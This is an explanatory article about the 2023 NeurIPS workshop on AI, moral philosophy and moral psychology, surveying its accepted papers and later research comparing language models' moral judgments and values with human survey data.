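# Papers accepted at MP2, the NeurIPS 2023 workshop on AI, moral philosophy and moral psychology

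## The workshop and its accepted papers

MP2 was a one-day workshop on AI and morality, held on 15 December 2023 at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its full title was "AI meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology: An Interdisciplinary Dialogue about Computational Ethics". Moral philosophy is the study of what is right and why, and moral psychology is the empirical study of how people make moral judgments. The organisers wanted to find out what either field could offer people who build AI systems, including large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. Much of the programme concerned alignment, which means making an AI system act on the values or intentions it is meant to serve.

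AI systems already make decisions with moral content when they give advice in a chat, ration a resource or choose which posts to highlight. Philosophers and psychologists have worked for decades on the underlying questions, such as whether people should follow rules or maximise good outcomes, and what to do when unsure which moral theory is correct. On NeurIPS's page for the workshop, the organisers named two obstacles to using that work. Each field has its own technical language, and many of the theories are too abstract to compute with. For example, a programmer can't implement a theory that people weigh harms against duties until someone specifies the weights.

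The organisers were Sydney Levine of the Allen Institute for AI, who studies moral judgment using methods from cognitive science, and the computer scientists Liwei Jiang, Zhijing Jin, Jared Moore and Yejin Choi. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas and the bioethicist Matthew Liao advised them. The day had five slots for invited talks, two poster sessions and a closing panel. According to the workshop's site, *AI meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology* (2023), the talk topics included aligning kidney-allocation algorithms with human values (Walter Sinnott-Armstrong), the neuroscience of how people understand other minds (Rebecca Saxe) and a "contractualist" account of moral thinking, in which morality rests on what people could agree to (Josh Tenenbaum).

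### The call and the selection

The organisers asked for papers that apply a theory from moral philosophy or moral psychology to the development or analysis of AI systems. The factual questions they suggested were which human values current systems already embody and whether these match the values of society at large. They also suggested questions about what ought to happen, especially which values AI should follow and whether current alignment practice amplifies "monolithic voices". They invited alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Papers could also treat AI as a tool for philosophers and psychologists.

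Submissions were three to eight pages long, not counting references, and the organisers promised that short papers would get full consideration. Review was double-blind. The site lists 32 reviewers with their fields: 18 in AI, seven in psychology, five in both, and two in philosophy. The workshop therefore had few specialists to judge the philosophical papers.

Every accepted paper got a poster. The organisers also offered a few accepted authors, preferably junior ones, a talk of five to seven minutes straight after an invited lecture. They had to present their own work and explain how it challenged or supplemented the lecture. Under an earlier NeurIPS call for papers (2023), a paper chosen for a short talk would not also appear as a poster, but the organisers later dropped this rule. Nora Ammann, for example, commented on Tenenbaum's lecture and also had a poster in the first session.

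The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could publish the same work elsewhere, as many did. For example, the recommended citation for *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2023), a poster at MP2, is to a preprint from the month after the workshop. A reader who looks up a workshop paper today will therefore often find a later version, sometimes longer and with a different title, and its numbers may differ from those on the poster.

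The tentative schedule numbered poster places 1 to 27 in the first session and 28 to 54 in the second, but not every place necessarily corresponds to an accepted paper. The highest poster number with an identified paper is 45. If the organisers numbered the posters without gaps, they accepted at least 45 papers and probably no more than 54. The definitive count would come from OpenReview, where the organisers took submissions, but no list of accepted papers is available from there.

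The acceptance rate is even harder to determine. In *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, slides for a talk eight days before the workshop, Jiang and Talat (2023) give the number of submissions as "50+". The workshop accepted nearly all submissions if that meant 55, and about half if it meant 100. Either way, acceptance at MP2 is weak evidence for a paper's conclusions, which have to be judged on the paper's own method or argument.

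### Value pluralism and moral exceptions

Value pluralism is the view that several distinct values are correct or legitimate and can conflict. Jiang's half of the slides has a good example of why it matters for AI. Two people judge the act of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. One says it is bad because people should always be honest, and the other says it is good because it helps the friend. Two people also judge the act of wearing a blue shirt, and neither of them cares. Score "good" as +1, "bad" as −1 and indifference as 0:

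- The lie gets +1 and −1, so its average is 0.
- The shirt gets 0 and 0, so its average is also 0.

A system that learns only the average score cannot tell a moral conflict from a matter of no moral interest, because the difference is in the variance of the scores (1 for the lie and 0 for the shirt). Jiang complains that RLHF and similar techniques lose variation in this way.

Spread alone does not establish pluralism, though, because people also disagree about plain matters of fact, where at most one side is right. A pluralist makes the further claim that both sides of the dispute about the lie appeal to something of real value, and that claim has to be assessed by philosophical argument, not by counting survey answers. Writers on AI sometimes conflate the two. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) contrasts Western societies, where people commonly regard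 sexual behaviour as a matter of personal freedom, with more community-oriented cultures, where people may treat it as a collective moral issue. The paper describes this as a diversity of "valid yet conflicting moral values", but a survey can show only that the values conflict.

A moral exception is a case in which people think it is acceptable to break a rule they otherwise hold. Most people object to cutting in line, but most would still let someone who is about to faint go first at a pharmacy counter. Rossi, Talamadupula and colleagues study the rule against cutting in line because an AI system with rigid constraints would block acts that people find acceptable in context. Another case, also from Jiang's slides, is a man who drives 50 miles an hour over the speed limit to get his wife to a hospital. His duty to protect his family is a reason to speed, while his duty to obey the law and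 other drivers' right not to be endangered are reasons not to.

Cases like these are useful to experimenters because a memorised rule is not enough to judge them. A model that has only learned "do not speed" will always classify the husband's speeding as wrong, whereas most people want to know how ill the wife is and how busy the road is.

### Describing judgments and justifying them

Several of the MP2 papers measure human-model agreement, which is how often or how closely a model's judgments match those of human participants on the same cases. High agreement does not by itself show that the model judges well.

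Suppose 100 people choose which of two patients should get a donated kidney. The patients have the same medical need and prospects, but one has a criminal record, and 70 people choose the other. Model A also chooses the patient without a record. Model B's answer is that a criminal record should not count and that a coin toss should decide. Model A therefore scores higher on human-model agreement. But the dispute is over whether a criminal record should count, and the survey doesn't settle that because it only measures what people think. Justifying Model A's choice would require a reason why the record matters, or a reason to trust the 70 participants on this kind of question.

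In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" that starts from people's considered judgments about cases and looks for principles that fit them. In her MP2 lecture, Regina Rini was to use this procedure as a guide for collecting moral judgments from crowds as training data. Jiang's slides cite it as the inspiration for Delphi, a model that Jiang and others had trained on 1.7 million human ethical judgments about everyday situations.

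But Rawls did not accept every judgment as it stood, and the slides pair his 1951 procedure with a "top-down constraint" from his later *A Theory of Justice*. The combination is known as reflective equilibrium. One adjusts principles to fit judgments about cases, and judgments to fit principles, until the two are consistent. Some such correction is needed because, as Jiang points out, hateful acts often grow out of a perception that members of a marginalised group are less moral than others. A model that reproduced the crowd's judgments perfectly would reproduce that perception too.

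It also matters whose judgments a model is compared with, since agreeing with a web forum is different from agreeing equally often with a panel of ethicists. In a critical survey of datasets for assessing LLMs' moral judgments, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues complain of a lack of theoretical grounding and sort the datasets by source, including text gathered from the web and material from scholars.

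Agreement with human judgment is still useful. A description of what people think is enough to predict whether the neighbours will mind someone mowing the lawn at midnight. Agreement can also be a sensible minimum, because a model that doesn't classify gratuitous cruelty as wrong has failed, and comparing its answers with almost anyone's will reveal that. But concluding that a model's judgments are right because they match people's requires an extra premise.

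### The identified papers

This account of the workshop's research is based on the fifteen papers with an identified poster number, which make up between a quarter and a third of the programme. They are not a random sample, so their mix of topics is weak evidence of the mix among the other papers.

Two of the papers present the same moral cases to models and people. *MoCa*, by Allen Nie and colleagues, takes its stories from earlier research in cognitive science, and *Off The Rails*, by Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues, generates new dilemmas from a template. Three others collect judgments from people only. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Kremer and colleagues set out to learn how individuals and groups would allocate kidneys. *Cross-cultural differences in evaluating offensive language and the role of moral foundations* treats the labelling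 of offensive text as a moral judgment that varies with culture. In *Morality is a Two-Way Street*, Anthis asks when people think an AI system itself deserves moral consideration. The essay includes a study in which 1,163 participants compared profiles of imaginary AIs.

Two more papers measure values rather than verdicts on cases. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Anna Leshinskaya and Alek Chakroff look for moral value in embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or passages. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Schmer-Galunder, Benkler and colleagues compare the values in LLMs' output with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. In *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) instead build a computational model of how people combine moral rules with cost-benefit reasoning.

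The remaining seven are arguments and proposals, and they disagree about where the problem of alignment begins. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, want alignment to target a defensible list of values. Rane and colleagues think that people and machines must first share the concepts used to express any values. Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, sees the problem as being that people's values change, that AI systems can affect how they change, and that only some of those changes are legitimate. Ammann defends the first of these premises at more length in *Premise one*, on the forum LessWrong.

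Mark Pock, Andre Ye and Jared Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, ask what it would mean for a model to have moral concepts. Brand and Nannini, in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, ground the explanation of automated decisions in moral duties and reciprocity. The last two papers are closer to engineering. *Case Repositories*, by Kevin Feng and colleagues, proposes guiding AI systems with collections of worked cases, and *Measuring Value Alignment*, by Fazl Barez and Philip Torr, mathematically defines how well norms of behaviour serve given values.

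| Poster | Title | Authors | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | *MoCa* | Nie and colleagues | Experiment comparing models with people |
| 05 | *Morality is a Two-Way Street* | Anthis | Essay with an experiment on people |
| 06 | *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* | Ammann | Philosophical argument |
| 11 | *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* | Brand and Nannini | Philosophical argument |
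| 12 | *Concept Alignment* | Rane and colleagues | Argument from philosophy and cognitive science |
| 15 | *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* | Maier and colleagues | Computational model |
| 17 | *Value as Semantic Embedding* | Leshinskaya and Chakroff | Measurement of models' representations |
| 20 | *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* | Sheraz and colleagues | Preferences learned from people |
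| 30 | *LLMs grasp morality in concept* | Pock, Ye and Moore | Philosophical argument |
| 32 | *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* | Hou and Green | Philosophical argument |
| 35 | *Cross-cultural differences in evaluating offensive language and the role of moral foundations* | Not confirmed | Study of people's judgments |
| 36 | *Case Repositories* | Feng and colleagues | Proposal |
| 38 | *Off The Rails* | Fränken and colleagues | Experiment comparing models with people |
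| 40 | *Measuring Value Alignment* | Barez and Torr | Formal proposal |
| 45 | *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* | Schmer-Galunder and colleagues | Measurement of values in text |

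## Experiments comparing models' moral judgments with people's

*MoCa* and *Off The Rails*, the two MP2 papers identified as giving the same moral cases to models and people, use a standard method from moral psychology. An experimenter changes one feature of a story, called a factor, such as whether anyone could have avoided the harm, and checks whether the verdict changes too. Researchers can learn more this way about why a model matches people, because the share of cases on which they match reveals little about the reasons.

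### MoCa

*MoCa* also passed the more selective review of the main NeurIPS conference, where it was a poster. Nie and colleagues first transcribed 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them, the question is who or what caused an outcome. In one, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. People tend to answer that Billy caused this, although it took the weight of both children. The other 62 stories are moral dilemmas in which the question is whether an act was permissible.

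The researchers then recorded which factors each story contains. The moral stories have five:

- whether the harm is a means (the agent reaches the goal through it) or a side effect (it only accompanies reaching the goal)
- whether the harm was avoidable or would have happened anyway
- whether the agent uses personal force, such as pushing someone
- whether the agent benefits too, or only other people do
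- whether the agent redirects the threat (a runaway train) or its potential victims (the workers on the track)

For each story, 25 people from the US and the UK answered yes or no. Nie and colleagues labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. They labelled the models' answers in the same way and counted how often the labels matched.

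| Model | Agreement on causal stories | Agreement on moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 36.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-v2 | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-v3 | 41.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 41.9% |

Agreement rose overall with newer and larger models, but unevenly. Davinci-v3, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did worse on the moral stories than its predecessor. The trend is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the first three models complete text and the last three are chat models. The researchers measured the two groups' answers differently, and *MoCa* warns against comparing them.

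Even the best scores are low. People were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, more than GPT-4. This is probably partly because chat models tend to give a definite answer where people split. GPT-4 did better on the 33 stories with a clear majority. For a randomly chosen pair of these stories, one that most people approve of and one that most people don't, GPT-4 favours the first about 74% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

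To estimate the weight of each factor, the researchers used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a difference between two averages. For inevitability it is:

AMCE = (share of "yes" answers when the harm is inevitable) − (share of "yes" answers when it is avoidable)

In an invented example, the harm in a story is either a means to an end or a side effect, and either avoidable or inevitable, which gives four stories. People judge the action permissible only in the two where the harm is a side effect.

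| Story | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect, avoidable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Side effect, inevitable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means, avoidable | No | No | Yes |
| Means, inevitable | No | Yes | No |

Both models agree with people on three stories out of four, but inevitability affects their judgments in opposite ways. A permits both inevitable harms and one of the two avoidable ones, so inevitability raises its approval by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. B permits both avoidable harms and one of the two inevitable ones, so inevitability lowers its approval by 0.5. People permit one harm of each kind, so inevitability has no effect on their approval. The 75% agreement rate doesn't show this difference between the models. The AMCE, in turn, doesn't show how the effect varies between stories. A's 0.5 is the average of no effect in the side-effect stories and a rise in approval from 0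 to 1 in the means stories.

In the real data, the models' weights differed from people's on several factors. People generally find a harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference between the two. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 resembled people in judging harm less permissible when it involved personal force. People were more likely to permit an act that also saved the agent's own life, while these two models leaned towards acts that benefit only others. Nie and colleagues suggest that this last difference may be desirable because a model has no life of its own to save.

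The models may not have misread the stories. The researchers asked four models to explain answers that differed from people's, and GPT-4 never misstated the facts in 20 such explanations. But when they asked an older model, davinci-v2, to label harms as means or side effects, it was right 58% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the more common label. That model, at least, may lack the preference because it does not reliably distinguish means from side effects.

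The AMCE estimates are also unbiased only if factors are spread randomly across stories, and these stories come from experiments other people designed for other purposes. For example, if the inevitable harms also happened to save more lives, the AMCE for inevitability would include the effect of the number saved. *MoCa* acknowledges a possible bias of this kind. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Adding "James is a consequentialist" raised davinci-v2's agreement on moral stories from 32% to 40%. The participants weren't simply consequentialists, however, since they overwhelmingly refused to permit killing five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others.

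### Off The Rails

Sixty-two moral stories is a small set, and experts take a long time to write carefully controlled ones. In *Off The Rails*, Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues had GPT-4 write them following a fixed plan called a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the harm is a means to the good outcome, arrows run from the action to the harm and from the harm to the good outcome. If the harm is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome. An extra arrow to the harm from an outside cause makes it inevitable. The agent either causes the harm or fails to prevent it.

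These three choices give eight versions of every scenario. The researchers turned the graph into a template with slots for elements such as the agent, the action and the harm. GPT-4 filled the slots, and a program combined the pieces into stories. In one, a kindergarten teacher could stop a new educational programme but doesn't. The programme helps the children learn, though its longer school hours tire them. The 50 scenarios produced 400 test items in total.

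In the workshop version, 100 people rated the items from 10 of the scenarios on two five-point scales, one for whether the act was permissible and one for whether the agent intended the bad outcome. Largely as predicted, people's intention ratings were 0.33 points higher when the harm was a means and 0.13 points higher when it was avoidable. GPT-4 showed the same two effects more strongly, and Claude 2 showed no clear pattern. None of the three factors had a clear effect on people's permissibility ratings.

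The most likely explanation was the severity of the harm. Raters gave the harms in the "means" stories an average severity of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 in the "side effect" stories. In one "means" story, a strategist orders the killing of a child. Severity strongly predicted the permissibility ratings, so it could easily have hidden the effects of the factors under study.

For the 2024 version, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues again generated 50 scenarios and 400 items, but asked GPT-4 to match mild harms with mild benefits. They first had 80 people rate the harms and benefits of 10 scenarios, and found no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions. Another 100 people then judged the mild stories. The table gives the differences in their permissibility ratings, with 95% credible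 intervals. The researchers had predicted that every difference would be positive.

| Difference in permissibility | Workshop version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect minus means | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) |
| Inevitable minus avoidable | 0.11 (−0.00 to 0.22) | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) |
| Omitting minus acting | 0.00 (−0.12 to 0.10) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.02) |

The effect of means is now distinguishable from zero but still small. The last row is puzzling. According to the paper's text, acting versus omitting had no credible effect, yet the interval excludes zero and the sign is the opposite of the one predicted. Participants found it slightly less permissible to let a harm happen than to cause it, whereas earlier psychology studies had usually found the opposite. Fränken and colleagues point out that an omission in their stories means not stopping another person,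 which differs from letting a runaway trolley take its course. That might explain why the usual effect is missing, but it doesn't obviously explain a reversal.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 agreed with people on the first two factors, rating harm less permissible when it was a means to an end or could have been avoided. But MoCa tested the same June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and found no clear preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means. How much a factor matters apparently depends on the stories and the form of the answer as well as on the model.

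A deeper problem with model-written items is that they may not contain the factor they are supposed to contain. GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both versions together. The researchers therefore requested them separately and had a person supervise that first stage. The remaining versions are derived from its output without further checking. In the workshop version of the paper, two authors judged that 88% and 92% of the completed templates had the right structure.

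Some doubtful items still got through. In one "means" story of the 2024 version, Noor renovates a park and residents lose the use of it for a while. This harm looks like a side effect, because the renovation would have worked just as well if the residents had all been on holiday. Items like this would shrink the measured difference between means and side effects.

Fränken and colleagues also attribute the weak effects to their scenarios, which are more varied and leave more unstated than trolley problems do. A reader may assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which makes the "avoidable" harm seem unavoidable. The researchers propose ruling out such substitutes in future stories. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems fair, since people have judged only 10 of the 50 scenarios and most of the promised scale is still to come.

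### Moral exceptions

None of the identified MP2 posters tests language models on moral exceptions. The closest is by Maier and colleagues, but it models people rather than testing an LLM. Their model of rules and cost-benefit reasoning captured how people learned to make moral decisions in a large online experiment.

The main test, MoralExceptQA, is a year older than the workshop. It comes from *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) and contains 148 cases of possible rule-breaking. Jin and Levine later helped organise MP2. In 66 of the cases, someone wants to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom, an airport or a classroom. When a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar, 88% of people would let them order without waiting. Only 5% would let someone skip to the front because their flight leaves in three hours. The cases differ in how long the others would have to wait, how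 badly off the person would be without cutting, and whether cutting defeats the purpose of the line. For example, a customer who returns because the deli gave them the wrong order has already waited their turn.

Other cases concern damage to a neighbour's property and an invented summer-camp rule against "cannonballing" into the pool. The rule is useful because it is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. If the rule exists to keep splashes off the children's art, it serves no purpose on a day without an art class.

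InstructGPT, a leading model of the time, was far too rigid. In more than 98% of its errors, it forbade an exception that most people allowed. Jin and colleagues therefore tried a series of prompts, called MoralCoT, modelled on a theory of how people handle such cases. The model answers questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act defeats that purpose, and who would gain or lose before it gives a verdict. The F1 score, which balances missed exceptions against wrongly granted ones, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100 overall and from 42 to 62 on the line-cutting cases.

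This is weaker evidence of humanlike reasoning than it looks. Accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, and a program that forbade everything would have reached 61%. The prompts mostly made the model more willing to grant exceptions, sometimes wrongly. InstructGPT also did worse than random guessing on the question about the rule's purpose, which is central to the theory. Kwon et al. (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, got much better results by using a language model only to extract the morally relevant features of a case, and a separate cognitive model to turn these into a verdict. This raised the best F1 score by 20 points. Language models of that period were apparently better at identifying such features than at weighing them.

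### Tests of newer models

Developers have long since replaced all the models that received these scores. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations still focused mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Some recent tests examine the models' reasoning instead.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025, at the language-processing conference EMNLP), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A second model sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist types, which appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight deontological types, which appeal to duties or rules such as treating everyone equally. The researchers then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist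 share to get a score between −1 and 1.

When models decided first and explained afterwards, the result was 0.23. When they reasoned first, it was 0.05, close to an even split, although the paper's abstract describes such reasoning as tending towards deontology. Models that reasoned first also chose to save the larger group more often, scoring 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.64 when they decided first. The explanation a model gives after a decision is therefore a poor guide to how it reasons beforehand.

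Samway and colleagues also found that more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when the groups were the same size. They interpret this as models adapting their ethical framework to the situation. A simpler explanation may be that the number of lives gives no reason to favor either group when the groups are the same size.

The results of MoCa and the 2025 study are not comparable, so they don't show that models have become more willing to sacrifice a few people for many. In MoCa, the researchers' impression from a small sample of explanations was that models were passive even when acting would save more people. In the 2025 study, six models trained to reason at length scored between 0.87 and 1.00 for saving the larger group, but the car in its dilemmas has to hit someone, so there is no passive option.

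*MoReBench* (2025) scores moral reasoning without specifying a correct verdict. For 1,000 scenarios, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as naming an affected party or avoiding harmful advice, and weighted each by importance. To check for bias, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The two sides scored about equally (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria don't seem to favor either. The benchmark relies on the experts' idea of good reasoning instead of treating the majority's verdict as the right answer.

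The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met on average 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics or coding. Comparisons between models need care, because companies often release only summaries of a model's reasoning, and longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27% of the criteria for weighing considerations, compared with 65% for the best open model, but this gap may partly reflect how much of the models' reasoning the graders could see.

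Neither study compares models with people factor by factor, as MoCa did, so they don't show whether newer models give the same weight as people do to whether harm was avoidable or was a means to an end. *MoralityGym* (2026) moves further from judging stories by studying agents that must make a series of decisions. It represents a dilemma as a "morality chain", an ordering of the norms at stake. One of its sample chains ranks harm that is a foreseen side effect above intended harm.

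## Measurements of values in texts and models

A model can favour some values over others without judging any case, for instance in how it writes a story or a political comment. Tests like *MoCa* would miss this. Two MP2 papers instead look for values, one in the text models write and the other in the embeddings models use to represent text.

### Values in generated text

A common way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) lists some weaknesses of this method: the answers depend on the wording of the items, the items cover few real situations, and the items may have appeared in the training data. A model's answers may also differ from its other output. It could answer that women have an equal right to a job and still write stories in which only men have jobs.

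Schmer-Galunder and colleagues instead analysed LLM-generated text and compared the values it implied with answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). The survey's latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories, according to *WorldValuesBench* (2024). The 290 questions include some on age, sex, religion and income, so researchers can compare a model with groups within a country as well as with the whole country.

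A second, smaller language model, trained for a task called Recognizing Value Resonance (RVR), links the text to the survey. It classifies a passage as resonating with a value statement, conflicting with it or neutral. *Recognizing Value Resonance with Resonance-Tuned RoBERTa* (Benkler, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) describes training such models on hand-labelled pairs of texts.

One WVS question is how far divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). As a statement, this becomes "Divorce is justifiable". Suppose an LLM writes 100 short passages about family life in some country. A story about a woman who flourishes after leaving her husband resonates with the statement, even if the word "justifiable" never appears. A story that praises a couple for staying together for the children conflicts with it, and a description of wedding food is neutral. The numbers and the scoring rule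 here are invented:

- The RVR model classifies 50 passages as resonating, 20 as conflicting and 30 as neutral, so the text scores (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3.
- The country's average survey answer is 3.7, which becomes −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The text is thus more favourable to divorce than the population is. The size of the gap means little by itself, because the first number is based on a count of passages and the second is an average of how strongly people approve. It is more informative to repeat the procedure for many statements and compare the gap across countries.

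Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that the generated text did not match the values of several nations that are not WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). These nations came from different clusters of the World Values Survey's cultural map, which groups countries whose people give similar answers to the survey. Across nations, the text also matched the values of some age groups less well than those of others.

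### Errors of the judging system

If the RVR model in the example had wrongly classified half of the 20 conflicting passages as neutral, the text would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.3. Errors equally common for every country would have little effect on comparisons between countries. But a judging system might well be worse at detecting disapproval expressed in an unfamiliar way, and its errors would then look like bias in the LLM.

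*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how large the errors are. Their later RVR model reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1 on held-out pairs from the hand-labelled corpus, the same as the older model. It reached only 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets from a public competition, though both scores beat the competition's winners. The tweets were labelled for their stance on a topic, which is a slightly different task. But text written by an LLM is also new material for the judge, so 0.97 is probably too optimistic.

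Even a correct classification is weak evidence of the writer's own values. Friedman and colleagues warn that a text can carry values its author didn't intend, and they advise against attributing the detected values to authors. They also had GPT-4 write comments for and against standardised tests in university admissions, and both sides strongly supported fair admissions. The method is good at finding such unrequested values, but when the prompt assigns a stance or a nationality, much of what the method measures is how the model represents the people it was told to imitate.

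### What a national average hides

Like the average score for the white lie, a national average can hide disagreement. The 3.7 in the divorce example could come from a country where 70% of people answer 1 and 30% answer 10. A model that always expressed mild disapproval would match that average, even though nobody in that country holds that view.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends using the WVS with language models on the grounds that national cultures show coherent tendencies despite their internal diversity, and that the survey records differences in values without assuming a universal moral framework. These are reasonable grounds for comparing countries, but they don't help determine whether a model can represent a minority. For that, researchers need the whole distribution of answers, or at least separate results for groups, such as the age groups in the MP2 paper.

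Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limit in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. They tested about twenty models on 19 kinds of behaviour, including divorce, tax evasion and political violence, using World Values Survey data from 55 countries. They also used a 2013 Pew Research Center survey covering eight topics in 39 countries.

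For most models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over five such pairs of terms and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They couldn't get these probabilities from OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a number between −1 and 1. The table gives some of the correlations between the scores and the survey averages, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

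| Model | How the researchers got the score | WVS | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Asked for a number | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Asked for a number | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | Asked for a number | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | Sentence probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sentence probabilities | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | Sentence probabilities | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that larger models and those trained to follow instructions often do better. The three best WVS results all come from models that were asked directly, though, so the method may explain part of their lead. Llama 3.3 is large and trained to follow instructions, yet it shows almost no correlation. Llama 2's negative correlation probably arises because its sentence probabilities reflect something other than moral opinions, such as how common a phrase is.

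The correlations also say less about culture than they seem to, because they combine differences between countries with differences between topics. In this invented example, the model gives both countries identical scores:

| | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, divorce | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Country A, theft | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Country B, divorce | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Country B, theft | −0.9 | −0.9 |

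The correlation is 0.92, but to achieve this the model only has to know that people everywhere object more to theft than to divorce. The researchers also calculated a separate correlation for each country, but this again compares topics with each other. A test of cultural knowledge has to check whether the model ranks countries correctly on a given topic.

Averaged over the models, the error was largest for political violence (0.95) and suicide (0.92), followed by theft and bribe-taking. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that questions about violence or extreme norms are particularly difficult for models. But a model whose scores all lay near zero would also make its largest errors on acts that nearly everybody condemns, which may explain the pattern. The survey averages may also be slightly off, because the researchers recoded missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If those zeros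 were included in the averages, they made behaviour look less accepted wherever many people declined to answer.

Other recent work examines differences between countries more directly, and the models mostly do poorly. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* found that models tend to understate these differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked a model for moral judgments in several languages. Its answers changed with the language but did not preserve the differences between the countries' populations. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. The MP2 paper's main finding has therefore held up reasonably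 well with newer models and different methods.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) examines models' own judgments of short moral stories. Compared with people, most models gave more weight to care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each company's larger models were further from the human baseline than its smaller ones. A more capable model could therefore become better at predicting Egyptians' survey answers while its own answers move away from theirs.

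### Disagreement among annotators

The labels used to train and test a judging system come from people, who often disagree. Researchers usually resolve disagreements with a rule, labeling a text as expressing a value if most annotators say it does (majority voting) or if at least one does (an inclusive rule). *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), a paper at an EMNLP workshop on uncertainty, estimated how reliable each annotator is and weighted the labels accordingly.

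The data were more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people of over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. The annotators had marked which of five "moral foundations" each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The probability that a text really expresses care, for example, is proportional to how common care is overall, multiplied by the probability of each annotator's answer if the text does express care.

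Suppose a fifth of texts express care. Annotator A recognises it in 80% of those texts and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. B and C are more cautious, with rates of 40% and 5%. For a text where A says yes and both B and C say no, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- The text expresses care: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0576
- It does not: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0722

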